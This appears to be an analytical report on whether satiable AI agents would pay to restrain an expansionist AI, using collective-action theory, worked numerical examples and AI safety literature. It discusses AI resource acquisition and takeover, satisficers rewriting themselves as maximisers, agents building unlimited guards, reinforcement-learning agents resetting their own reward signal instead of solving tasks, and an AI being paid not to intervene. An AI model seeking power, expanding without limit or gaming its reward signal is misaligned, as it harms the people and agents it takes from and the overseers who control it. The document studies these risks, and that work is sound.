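# Second-order free-riding among satiable AI agents that could restrain an expansionist

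## The argument and the terms it uses

Second-order free-riding is benefiting from enforcement while leaving the burden of it to others. Social scientists have studied it since about 1980, mostly in groups whose members want the same thing and have to stop one another from cheating. It also arises when many agents each want a limited amount and one agent, the expansionist, wants ever more. The others would all be better off if someone restrained the expansionist, but doing so is a heavy burden. Any agent that takes on that burden also protects those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to wait for others to act.

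One reason to expect that insatiable AI systems will not crowd out the rest is that other systems would hold them back. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026) compares this to coalition politics, where the other parties band together to beat one that is taking over, provided that power is roughly equal and the agents can police defectors. This argument depends on some agent being willing to bear the burden of forming the coalition.

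### Goals, stakes and restraint

A goal is satiable if a finite amount of resources fulfils it, so that more adds nothing or almost nothing. For example, an agent whose only task is to maintain one bridge needs steel, paint and some computing time, but beyond a certain amount, more resources do nothing for the bridge. That amount is the agent's satiation point, and anything it holds above that is surplus. A goal is open-ended if more resources always serve it better. An agent that wants as many bridges as possible can always use more steel.

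Most agents have several goals, and a single open-ended one is enough to make the whole set open-ended. *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a person who wants only so much oxygen but also wants to keep improving the world. Taken together, that person's preferences can never be fully satisfied. This report therefore calls an agent satiable only if all of its goals are satiable.

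Diminishing returns are not enough to make an agent satiable either. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It would be satiable if more resources eventually added no value, but if every doubling of its resources added the same amount of value, it would never stop wanting more.

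An expansionist is an agent that keeps enlarging its share of resources at the expense of others. The word describes conduct, whereas "open-ended" describes a goal, so an agent with an open-ended goal need not be an expansionist. It might grow only by trade or by using what nobody else has claimed. Open-ended goals and expansionist conduct coincide in the "locust-like" value systems that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), in which only growing and consuming resources matters.

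Restraint is action that stops, deters or reverses an expansionist's gains, at some sacrifice to the agent taking it. An agent's stake is how much worse off it would be, judged by its own goals, if nobody restrained the expansionist. The largest stakeholder is the agent with the greatest stake, which may not be the agent with the largest holdings.

A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, whether or not they contributed, and that one member can enjoy without leaving less for the others. National defence and lighthouses have both properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that other goods have only one. For example, anyone may fish in the open sea, but a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the rest. A theatre can turn away people without tickets, even though an extra spectator would leave no less for the others to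 enjoy. Restraint that stops an expansionist altogether resembles national defence in having both properties.

### Two orders of free-riding

First-order free-riding is failing to do one's own part, either by taking what one ought to leave alone or by not contributing. Second-order free-riding is failing to help enforce the rule against those who do either. An agent can free-ride in the second way without doing so in the first. For example, a satisfied agent can keep to its own holdings and take nothing from others, yet leave them to restrain an expansionist without its help.

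The label "second-order" is strictly right only if the expansionist belongs to a group that has a rule against taking. In that case, its taking is the first-order offence and restraining it is enforcement. If the expansionist is an outsider, like an invading army, restraining it is ordinary collective defence, and an agent that does not contribute is free-riding at the first order. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of contributing resources to a public good is volunteering for military service against an external threat.) The gains and losses are the same in both cases, but the available means of restraint may differ, since only an insider has a good name or membership in the group to lose.

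The second-order idea grew out of a gap in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in large groups will not act for a common interest without selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments given to individuals according to whether they contribute. In 1970, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked who would supply these incentives. They reasoned that if collective action is always irrational, so is rewarding or punishing others to bring it about, and selective incentives therefore cannot explain collective action as Olson wanted.

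The sociologist Pamela Oliver took up the dispute. According to Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, using an incentive to make others cooperate does provide a public good, and so it invites free-riding in its turn. But Frohlich and Oppenheimer had moved too fast. The costs and gains of enforcing generally differ from the costs and gains of cooperating, so it may pay someone to punish shirkers even where it would not pay that person to contribute. Oliver wrote the enforcer's decision as an inequality. Let k be the number of others who cooperate, G(k) what the enforcer receives when k of them do, and U what the reward or punishment costs the enforcer. In simplified form, enforcing is rational when

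E′[G(k)] − E[G(k)] > U

where E is the expected value without enforcement and E′ the expected value with it. The left-hand side contains only the enforcer's own gain. What enforcement does for everybody else appears nowhere in the sum, which is why a self-interested agent can turn down enforcement that would be a bargain for the group.

Two further points in Oliver's article bear on expansionists. First, the free-rider problem can recur when enforcers are rewarded, because someone has to provide the rewards. Oliver's example is the workplace charity drive, where business leaders get luncheons and thank-you listings in newspapers for pressuring their employees to give. Second, punishment takes less effort as more people cooperate, because fewer remain to punish. If everyone complies, the only effort is in making the threat. This second point may not hold for a lone expansionist among many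 satisfied agents, even though there is only one agent to punish. Oliver considered the number of potential cooperators and deliberately left aside their relations with an "enemy", and one powerful expansionist may well be harder to punish than a dozen petty shirkers.

Oliver (1980) called enforcement a "higher-order" decision, though later papers sometimes cite the article for the phrase "second-order", which is not Oliver's. In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished elementary cooperation, which is doing one's share, from instrumental cooperation, which is helping to set up a system of sanctions so that others do theirs. Yamagishi proposed that people in large groups, who cannot keep each other in line by watching one another, cooperate by building such a system. The modern phrase appears in the title of Heckathorn (1989), *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider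 Problem*. Heckathorn compared cooperation at the two levels, found the second-order kind surprisingly robust relative to the first, and concluded that hypocrisy, in the sense of making others cooperate while shirking oneself, may help collective action start and survive bad times.

That result is a reason not to assume that enforcement is harder to get than compliance. It does not transfer directly to satisfied agents, because they keep the rule and leave others to enforce it, which is the opposite of what Heckathorn's hypocrites do.

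### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the case for expecting trouble among satiable agents runs as follows.

1. A satisfied agent loses something if the expansionist goes unrestrained.
2. Restraint protects payers and non-payers alike.
3. Paying for restraint costs the payer something it values.
4. So each satisfied agent prefers that others pay.
5. So either nobody pays, or the agent with the most at stake pays for everything.

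The first three steps are premises, and each could be false in a particular case. An agent with no stake in restraining the expansionist does not care whether anyone does it. If restraint protected only the agents that contributed to it, as a lock protects only the house it is fitted to, each agent would provide its own and none could free-ride. An agent that could contribute resources it had no use for would have little reason to wait for others to contribute instead. But if all three premises hold, step 4 is hard to deny, because an agent gets the same benefits when others provide the restraint and keeps the resources it would have used.

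Step 5 is a much stronger claim. Even if every agent would rather another restrained the expansionist, they might all reluctantly share the burden. Step 5 therefore also requires that the agents cannot bind each other to share it, and that each considers only its own gains and losses. Even then the argument has a gap, because if two agents each have enough at stake to act alone, nothing in steps 1 to 4 determines that the one with more at stake will act, and both may wait.

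The two outcomes in step 5 match two forms of the free-rider problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. In the non-production form, which is the worse outcome, the incentive not to contribute prevents the group from producing the good at all, so no one can free-ride on it. In the free-riding form, some members produce the good and others benefit without contributing.

### Nine satisfied agents and one expansionist

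Suppose nine satisfied agents hold 90 units of resources between them, and an expansionist will take 40% of every holding unless somebody stops it. Stopping it takes 12 units, no matter who supplies them. If nobody stops it, the nine lose 36 units in total.

In the equal version, each agent holds 10 units and stands to lose 4. In the unequal version, one agent holds 50 and stands to lose 20, while the other eight each hold 5 and stand to lose 2. The table shows what each agent has left in the three cases that matter to it.

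| Agent | Holding | Left if another agent pays | Left if nobody pays | Left if it pays alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal version, each of nine | 10 | 10 | 6 | −2 |
| Unequal version, the large holder | 50 | 50 | 30 | 38 |
| Unequal version, each of eight small holders | 5 | 5 | 3 | −7 |

Every agent does best when another agent spends the units needed to stop the expansionist, as in step 4. Agents differ in how they rank the other two cases. In the equal version, an agent acting alone would spend 12 units to save 4, so it is better off submitting. It would also have to borrow to spend that much, which is why the figure is negative. Since no agent gains by acting alone, the expansionist takes its 36 units if each agent considers only its own position. Together, the nine agents could save those 36 units by spending 12. Split evenly, each would spend one and a third units to avoid losing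 4.

In the unequal version, the large holder uses 12 units to save 20, a net gain of 8, even if the other eight contribute nothing. The eight small holders then keep their combined 16 units without contributing. Olson calls a group with a member like the large holder a privileged group. *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn 1996) places the threshold at the point where a member would lose more by defecting than by contributing.

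In both versions, restraint would save the nine agents 36 units and use up 12, for a net gain of 24. The versions differ only in how the stakes are distributed, but this changes the prediction from no restraint to restraint by one agent, who supplies all 12 units. The left-hand side of Oliver's inequality is 4 in the first version and 20 in the second, compared with the 12 units that restraint requires in both. A group's total interest in stopping an expansionist is therefore a poor guide to whether self-interested members will stop it.

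Real agents may contribute less or more than predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a "sucker effect", a reluctance to contribute while others ride free, which can persist even when contributing would leave the contributor better off. A large holder who feels this reluctance might forgo its 8 units rather than contribute while eight others ride free. But people also often care what others think of them, and equals who do might contribute even when they are predicted not to.

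The example also assumes that 12 units are enough to stop the expansionist. Beren notes that being more powerful than any other agent is far from being more powerful than all of them combined. The argument concerns expansionists weak enough for the others to stop, because if one could defeat all nine together, it would not matter who contributed to restraining it.

The most artificial assumption is that every unit is equally valuable to its holder. This cannot always be true for a satiable agent, which values units above its satiation point little or not at all but may value units below it highly. The large holder's loss of 20 might therefore not matter to its goals, and one of the small holders might have the most at stake.

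## What a satiable agent stands to lose, and what paying costs it

Whether a satisfied agent has reason to contribute to restraint depends on how much a theft would hurt its goals and how much contributing would. For a satiable agent, both harms can be much smaller than the number of units stolen or contributed. The calculations below are illustrations that use the nine agents from the earlier example and do not come from the literature.

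### Three kinds of satiable agent

A threshold agent wants s units and has no use for more. Its utility, meaning the number that measures how well its goals are served, is min(w, s), the smaller of its holdings w and its satiation point s. If it starts with a surplus r = w − s, a theft of L units sets it back by

stake = max(0, L − r)

and a payment of c units sets it back by max(0, c − r). The same surplus cushions both. If it covers the theft, the agent has no stake and premise 1 is false. If it covers the payment, paying costs the agent nothing it values and premise 3 is false. If it covers neither, the surplus drops out of the comparison, and the agent gains by acting alone whenever c is less than L, just as if every unit counted.

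A tapering agent always gets something from another unit, but soon almost nothing. A standard way to write its utility is 1 − e^(−w/k), where k sets how quickly the value runs out. The goal is 63% fulfilled at k units, 95% at 3k and over 99% at 5k. Losing L units costs this agent

e^(−w/k) × (e^(L/k) − 1)

and paying c units costs it the same expression with c in place of L. The first factor shrinks fast as holdings grow, so a rich tapering agent barely feels either one. But the factor is the same in both, so it cancels when the agent compares them. An agent with 50 units and an agent with 500 will make the same choice about a given theft and a given bill.

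Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses it to quantify how cautious an AI agent should be, partly because trainers can then tell which choice is right without knowing what the agent already holds. With k at $100, the agent would choose an even chance of $100 or nothing over a guaranteed $37, but not over a guaranteed $39.

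A security seeker cares about the probability of never falling below s. It stands to lose however much that probability would drop if nobody restrained the expansionist. If it spends units on restraint, it loses the protection those units gave. Suppose an agent exactly at s has a 10% chance that some later accident will push it below, and that each unit of surplus halves the chance. Two units of surplus reduce it to 2.5%, and six reduce it to about 0.16%. Each additional unit therefore has some value to a security seeker, but less than the one before. An agent already below s has failed and has nothing further to lose.

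### Nine equals with something to spare

In the version where nine agents hold 10 units each, suppose that all nine are threshold agents with a satiation point of 8. Each then has a surplus of 2. The theft of 4 units would leave each agent with 6, which is 2 short of satiation, so its stake is half of what the expansionist takes from it. The nine surpluses total 18, more than the 12 units that restraint requires. If the agents split the 12 units equally, each contributes one and a third, keeps eight and two-thirds, and gives up nothing it values. One agent still cannot supply all 12 alone.

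Premise 3 therefore fails if the nine agents split the 12 units needed. Step 4 also fails, because an agent that contributes its share out of surplus has no reason to prefer that another agent contribute instead. But it may have no reason to contribute either. Six agents giving 2 units each would raise all 12, so three could contribute nothing without harming anyone. If four contributed nothing, the other five could raise only 10 from their surpluses, and the expansionist would go ahead.

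There is also a cost in paying towards an effort that fails. Suppose an agent has spent its one and a third units and the total still falls short. The expansionist then takes 40% of the eight and two-thirds that remain, leaving 5.2 units where the agent would otherwise have had 6. So the surplus had some value after all, as a cushion against the theft it failed to stop. A decisive payment saves the agent 2 units that it values, and a wasted one loses it 0.8. Paying is worthwhile only if the chance of being decisive is more than two-fifths of the chance that the effort fails anyway. That is not a demanding condition, but an agent that expects nobody else to pay will not meet it. (A pledge that binds only once enough others have signed would remove the risk.)

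The other two kinds of agent lose some fulfilment or security even when they share the burden of restraint. If the nine are tapering agents that are 95% fulfilled at 8 units, contributing an even share lowers each agent's fulfilment by about 1.5 percentage points, while the theft would lower it by about 8.2. If they are security seekers with the accident risk described above, contributing raises each agent's chance of later falling below the threshold from 2.5% to 6.3%, while the theft would certainly put it below. Both kinds would rather that others contributed, as step 4 predicts, but both do far better by sharing the burden than by submitting.

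Security seekers also have a lower maximum contribution. A threshold agent would give up to 4 units to prevent a loss of 4. A security seeker would give at most its surplus of 2, because giving more would take it below the threshold, just as the theft would.

### The largest holder and the largest stakeholder

In the unequal version, where one agent holds 50 units and eight hold 5 each, the large holder was willing to contribute the whole amount needed as long as every unit counted equally. If all nine are instead threshold agents with a satiation point of 4, the first theft leaves the large holder with 30 units, more than seven times what it can use, so it has no stake in preventing that theft. Each small holder drops from 5 units to 3, which is 1 below its satiation point.

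The eight small holders have a stake, but their combined surplus is only 8 units. To raise 12, each would have to contribute 1.5, which would cut into what it can use and leave it with 3.5. That is still better than the 3 it would have after the theft, so the eight could gain by acting together. The large holder could contribute almost four times the full 12 from its surplus, but it has no reason to. The small holders can't win its help by offering it resources, since it already has all it can use.

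Suppose each tapering agent is 95% fulfilled at 4 units. The theft then lowers a small holder's fulfilment by 8.2 percentage points and the large holder's by less than two parts in ten billion. Comparing these figures assumes that complete fulfilment counts the same for every agent. If the expansionist takes the same fraction from everyone, agents that were about 72% fulfilled before the theft have the most at stake. Richer agents lose hardly any fulfilment, and poorer ones have less to lose.

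The large holder would still pay the 12 units if success were certain, because it would lose even less by paying than from the theft. It is far more hesitant if restraint might fail. If it pays and restraint fails, the expansionist takes 40% of its remaining 38 units and leaves it with 22.8, compared with 30 if it had done nothing. An agent that values every unit equally would pay if the chance of success were above 47%. The large holder, which values each additional unit less, needs a chance above 99.5%. This declining value makes it reluctant to gamble on stopping an expansionist, just as it makes it reluctant to gamble on taking over.

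So far the expansionist has stolen only once. The next table shows how the threshold agents fare under repeated thefts of 40%, assuming that nobody replaces what they lose.

| Thefts so far | Large holder has | Large holder falls short by | Each small holder has | Each small holder falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
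| 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The large holder first drops below 4 in the fifth round, since 50 × 0.6^5 is 3.9. In general, an agent is safe until the number of thefts exceeds ln(w/s) ÷ ln(1/0.6), so doubling its holdings keeps it safe for only one or two more rounds. If the thefts go on indefinitely, every agent eventually loses the full 4 units it cares about, so the large holder's stake catches up with those of the small holders but never exceeds them.

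However, the agent cannot safely wait for the fifth round. After the third theft it has 10.8 units and can no longer pay 12 by itself. Its last chance to pay alone comes after the second theft, when paying would leave it with 6 units and its own shortfall is still three thefts away. An agent that looks only two thefts ahead, rather than three, will notice the danger one round too late. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it keeps the cost of restraint at 12 after the expansionist has taken 57.6 of the original 90 units.

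So the largest holder may not have the largest stake, and over a short enough period it may have none. This depends largely on whether needs grow with holdings. If the large holder's satiation point were 40, the first theft would leave it 10 short, and it would gladly give up 2 units below that point to prevent the theft.

The planning horizon may matter even more for AI systems. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith treats a long enough time horizon as a precondition, because power is useless to an agent whose concerns end before it can gain and use that power. For example, extra computing power doesn't help with a coding task due in ten minutes if it takes longer than that to acquire. Carlsmith also doubts there is a strong commercial case for AI systems that plan over unbounded periods. A short horizon would keep AI systems from expanding, but it would also give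 them little reason to restrain a slow expansionist.

### Goals that need defending

All this assumes that a satiation point stays fixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that in practice it would not. A single open-ended preference could absorb any amount of resources, and they give two ways in which a goal that looks limited could do the same. An AI might never be certain it had achieved the goal, and so keep using resources to raise the probability by tiny amounts. Or it might want to protect something until the end of time, and so keep building defences against remote dangers such as aliens arriving millions of years from now. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could use more resources to check the colour and to stop anyone from painting the car blue.

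Both ideas go back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One of his examples is a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small region, such as its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to fortify that region and to calculate better ways of using it. Self-replicating space probes would make each further acquisition easier, so the superintelligence might never stop acquiring resources, even with steeply declining returns. The other example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them, becoming slightly surer each time that it had made 32.

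The objection is that threshold agents will in practice behave as security seekers. That seems right for many goals, since an agent that wants to keep its 8 units next year has a use for a ninth today. But Bostrom's paperclip example holds only if acquiring more resources has no relevant downside for the agent. He also allows that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile.

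The security seeker with 2 units of surplus shows how much this condition matters. A third unit would lower its chance of falling short by 1.25 percentage points, and each further unit would lower it by half as much as the one before. If it can get these units only by taking them from neighbours, and each theft carries a 0.1% risk of ruinous retaliation, it will take four units and then stop, because a seventh unit of surplus would reduce its risk by less than the retaliation adds. If the risk of retaliation is 1%, it stops after taking one unit, and at 2% it takes nothing. If the resources are unclaimed and free, as in Bostrom's case of a superintelligence without rivals, it never stops.

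Carlsmith makes a related point about a later version of the story, in which an AI told to make a single paperclip takes over the world to be extra sure that it has made one. That story is set in a world where takeover is very easy. An agent that might fail has to weigh a slight gain in certainty against everything it would lose if it failed. The objection is therefore strong when one agent is far more powerful than the rest and much weaker among rough equals, which is the situation where restraint is possible.

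Wanting to keep its resources indefinitely also gives an agent more reason to support restraint. The large holder with 50 units had no stake as a threshold agent looking one theft ahead. If it wants to keep its 4 units forever, it faces certain failure in the fifth round, and it has 46 spare units it can use to prevent this. An agent in that position will contribute a lot, and early.

A satiable agent that fears losing its holdings might prefer defences that protect only itself, which do nothing for the small holders. It might also decide that the surest defence is to leave no other agent strong enough to threaten it, and so become an expansionist itself. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this possibility about humans, whom a satisfied AI might still regard as dangerous because they could build a rival to it. Fear of loss therefore makes an agent more willing to restrain an expansionist but harder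 to trust with the job. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether others would restrain the agent in turn.

### Whether satiable agents stay satiable

An agent might also abandon its own limits. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong considered a satisficer, an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If a maximiser of the same utility would do at least as well in expectation, becoming one is a simple way for a self-improving satisficer to reach its target.

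In a commenter's example, Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she may take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which would raise her expected total to 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

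The example works because Sally's limit applies to the average over all outcomes. Another commenter distinguished her from an agent whose limit applies to each outcome separately. Sally has utility min(E[x], 9), where x is the number of paperclips and E the expected value, and the other agent has E[min(x, 9)]. A tiny chance of an enormous number of paperclips can raise the average to nine and so satisfy Sally. The other agent would reject that gamble and make nine. The threshold agents in this section have the second kind of limit. They already maximise a quantity that has a ceiling, and would achieve their own goals less well if they began to maximise holdings. Armstrong accepted that agents with such a ceiling are already maximisers, and thought the remaining disagreement was about words.

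Armstrong also makes an exception for cases where other agents penalise maximisers. Among satisfied agents that restrain expansionists, such cases would be the norm, provided that some agent supplies the resources for the penalties.

Delegation is a harder problem. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, imagines a lazy person who could create a hard-working servant to do everything from then on. The person's modest wants give no protection if the servant has no limits. A satisfied agent that found it tiresome to restrain the expansionist might similarly build a guard to do it, and a guard ordered to grow as strong as possible would be a second expansionist.

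Yudkowsky and Soares also expect limits to be fragile because they think pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little and then stopping. They describe the argument about adding up satisfied and unsatisfied preferences as a simplification of this one. Their claim is a prediction about what training will produce, based on their reading of past research, and the page includes no experiment that tests it.

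Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, is more hopeful about building such agents. He suggests that giving a superintelligence a "highly resource-satiable goal" might be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want. He also considers human values fairly resource-satiable, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

That preference shows diminishing returns but gives little evidence of where satiation sets in. A tapering agent would make the same choice whether k was one galaxy or a hundred, and with k at a hundred it would still be only 63% fulfilled after acquiring a hundred galaxies. An agent can be satiable in Bostrom's sense and still have a great deal of expanding to do before it is satiated. Until then, its neighbours may find it hard to tell from an agent with an open-ended goal.

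Some experimental evidence suggests that capping an agent's reward does not by itself make it well behaved. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, and gave them a signal of satisfied needs whose total was provably capped. In both tasks, the agents learned to relieve their needs directly and left the task unsolved, even though solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. When resetting the signal carried a modest penalty, the agents solved the task. An agent that can reset its own signal without penalty might similarly have no stake in a theft, because the signal would show its needs as satisfied whatever the expansionist took.

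Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers grant an AI's unintended wants that take few resources to satisfy, such as a wish for high scores, as long as they do not catch it undermining their control. An AI with only such wants then has something to lose by rebelling. If developers give it 99% of what it could hope for and it is 90% sure they will keep doing so, it should not rebel unless it thinks its chance of success is above about 89%.

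The proposal depends on the AI having no ambitious preferences left over once its modest ones are satisfied. If nine-tenths of an AI's preferences were modest and one-tenth were ambitious, satisfying the modest ones would leave the ambitious ones to determine nearly everything it does, although the modest ones would still make it wary of getting caught.

Redwood Research adds that outsiders would find a satisfied AI harder to win over. This matters for restraint because an expansionist could be one of those outsiders. Forethought estimates that payments of around 10 cents a day might be enough to keep a misaligned but risk-averse AI cooperative. If an agent's wants can be met that cheaply, an expansionist could also pay it not to intervene, unless someone else has already met those wants.

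Finding out what an agent wants may be the largest obstacle. Redwood's author tried the procedure on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, offering a charity donation or a chance at whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own, and the author was unsure how far to believe it. Satisfied agents would face the same uncertainty when deciding how much each should contribute to restraining an expansionist. They may be able to see an agent's holdings, but its surplus also depends on its satiation point, which they cannot see. They may therefore be unable to tell an agent with nothing to spare from one that is waiting for others to contribute.

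## When restraint is a public good, and why equals wait for each other

Premise 2 is that restraint protects all agents, whether or not they contribute to it. Whether this is true depends on the method. An agent can disable the expansionist, deter it, guard its own holdings, or guard them in a way that sends the expansionist to a neighbour. Disabling and deterring can protect agents that contributed nothing, but guarding usually cannot.

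### Whom each method protects

Disabling an expansionist means removing its ability to take, for example by shutting down the machines it runs on. It can then take from nobody, so the agents that disabled it cannot keep the others from sharing in the safety. States face the same situation when one terrorist group threatens several of them. According to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023), each country's raids and arrests are a public good for all the targeted countries, which tempts each to leave the work to others.

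Retaliation, by contrast, can fall only on those who contribute to restraint. After the United States bombed Libya in April 1986 with the help of British airbases, attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months and took about a year to return to their earlier level. An agent that helps to disable an expansionist may therefore lose more than the resources it contributes, which is another reason to leave the task to others.

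Deterrence protects everyone as long as the threat covers thefts from everyone and the expansionist believes it. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc that they own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, the people can do nothing or punish it at some loss to themselves. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, and worst if it steals and is punished, so it buys if it expects punishment. But it has reason to expect punishment only if punishing would harm the people less than the theft does.

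Thompson treats the people as a single actor, which assumes that they don't free-ride. That assumption decides the outcome in the equal version of the nine-agent example. If the nine acted as one, they would gain by restraining the expansionist, so it would have to take their threat seriously. But if they acted separately, none of them would gain by restraining it alone, and it could ignore all nine threats. Free-riding can therefore make deterrence fail before the expansionist has stolen anything.

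Rivalry between expansionists may provide some of the same restraint without anyone having to make a sacrifice. In another version of Thompson's model, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to a rival's territory, so it takes less from them to keep them from leaving. This helps only people who can take their holdings with them.

Guarding is different because a lock protects only what is behind it, so other agents can't free-ride on it. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) adds a second private remedy, which is to make a successful attack less harmful. An agent that backs up its data elsewhere loses less in a theft, whatever its neighbours do, and they can't free-ride on its backups.

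Some guarding harms the neighbours by diverting attacks to them. When airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, aircraft hijackings fell steeply, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose greatly over the next three years. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that stronger security at American embassies in the 1970s and 1980s led to fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more on diplomats outside them.

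Grossklags and colleagues model this as a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker always strikes only the least protected player. In its simplest form, if everyone adds the same amount of protection, nobody is any safer. Yet each player wants slightly more protection than the least protected player, and in almost all the settings they examined, the players spend more on protection than would be best for the group. Unlike free-riding, which produces too little restraint, diversion produces too much guarding. An agent could go further and shelter the expansionist in return for a promise to take only from others.

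### Where defence is cheap

Suppose each of the nine equal agents can make its holding completely safe for 1 unit. Each will do so, because it has 4 units at stake. Together they spend 9 units, less than the 12 needed to stop the expansionist, and the free-rider problem disappears.

At 3 units per lock, each agent still buys one, but now the nine spend 27 units when 12 would have been enough. Locks also limit what agents will give to a joint effort, because an agent that can buy safety for 3 units has no reason to contribute more, even with 4 at stake. The expansionist can still grow on whatever nobody guards.

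How low the defender's costs must be to deter an attacker depends on what each side stands to gain. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian considers a contest whose outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit has the advantage. If that is the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If it is the attacker, the attacker keeps making an effort and the defender has to make its maximum effort.

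In the nine-agent example, an agent defending a single holding has 4 units to lose, and the expansionist has 4 to gain. If every unit counts equally for both, guarding works whenever a unit of effort burdens the defender less than it burdens the attacker. A threshold agent with 2 units of surplus has only 2 at stake, so a unit of effort must burden it less than half as much as it burdens the attacker. If one battle decides all nine holdings, the expansionist has 36 units to gain, and a unit of effort must burden a lone defender less than one-ninth as much.

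Nobody knows whether defence will take so few resources among advanced AI systems. In his 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith imagined a race to settle galaxies in which burning up a whole galaxy lets an agent reach the next one slightly faster. An agent that wants paperclips would agree to a slower race, because it can't make paperclips from a galaxy that has been burnt. A locust-like agent wants only to grow and consume, so it would refuse, and it would also welcome an arms race. Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require limits on such agents, but warned that the power to impose those limits could itself lead to tyranny or stagnation.

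This rules out one kind of bargain, but not every use of incentives. Satisfied agents can still make agreements with one another, and an agent that values growth has reason to avoid a theft that would leave it smaller. Appealing to that agent's patience is harder. Thompson finds that a sufficiently patient AI would spare its victims so it could keep taking from them, but an agent in a hurry to consume everything might not.

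A commenter on the talk replied that there is around an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space. Distant resources are hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can protect them with a small fraction of what an attacker would need. On this view, most of the satisfied agents could simply guard what they have, and leaving locust-like agents entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

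The same commenter gave reasons for doubt. The most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge an attack. It might also be possible to trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of space that would spread and destroy everything in its path. The commenter put the chance of that at about 40%. No agent could protect itself from this alone, so preventing it would again be a public good. These percentages are personal guesses, and Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are that defence would win. The argument that defence would win also relies on distance, which does not protect AI agents that run in the same data centre.

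### How contributions combine

When restraint is a public good, it also matters how the agents' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares the usual case, where the total contribution counts, with cases where only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts. There can also be a threshold below which the total achieves nothing. Which rule applies depends on the method used to restrain an AI agent.

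| What counts | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Watching for thefts, where each watcher adds a chance of noticing one | The agents watch too little |
| Best single effort | Finding a flaw that allows someone to shut the expansionist down | Everyone waits, or several agents do the same work |
| Weakest link | Refusing to rent it computing power | One provider accepts its business |
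| Threshold | Voting to expel it from a shared system | The votes fall short |

With total effort, each agent contributes until one more unit would cost it more than it gains. In Varian's notation, it stops where

v × P′(X) = c

where v is what success is worth to that agent, c the cost of a unit of effort, X everyone's effort added together and P′(X) the increase in the chance of success from one more unit. The group would do best to continue until P′(X) multiplied by everyone's gains, added together, had fallen to c.

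For example, suppose success is worth 4 units to each of nine agents, and the chance of success is 1 − e^(−X/2), where X is their total contribution. Left to themselves, the nine contribute about 1.4 units in total and have a 50% chance of success. The best total for the group is about 5.8 units, which gives a 94% chance. Two such agents would also contribute about 1.4 units in total, so adding equal agents raises the group's total stake in success without raising its total contribution.

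In a weakest-link problem, an agent cannot free-ride because its own failure to contribute ruins the result. Hirshleifer found that this greatly reduces the shortfall in provision. Varian adds that any number of equal agents can reach the level that is best for the group, although each will match a lower level if it expects the others to choose one. When costs differ, the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone, so each additional agent adds another chance of failure.

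Cutting off an expansionist's supplies can fail if even one supplier doesn't take part. Sandler (2005), in *Collective versus unilateral responses to terrorism*, gives the example of freezing terrorists' assets, which non-participating countries can undo. Similarly, if eight of nine providers refuse to rent computing power to an expansionist, it can rent from the ninth. This is less of a problem among satiable agents, because a provider that already has all it can use gains nothing by accepting the expansionist's money, though it might still give in to threats.

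Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is worse when only the best single effort counts. But the research group AI Impacts (2016) puts defence against large asteroids in this category and expects someone to provide it, because at least one country is likely to have the means and a strong enough interest. Provision again depends on whether any single agent gains more from acting than it gives up. If none does, small contributions from all of them achieve nothing.

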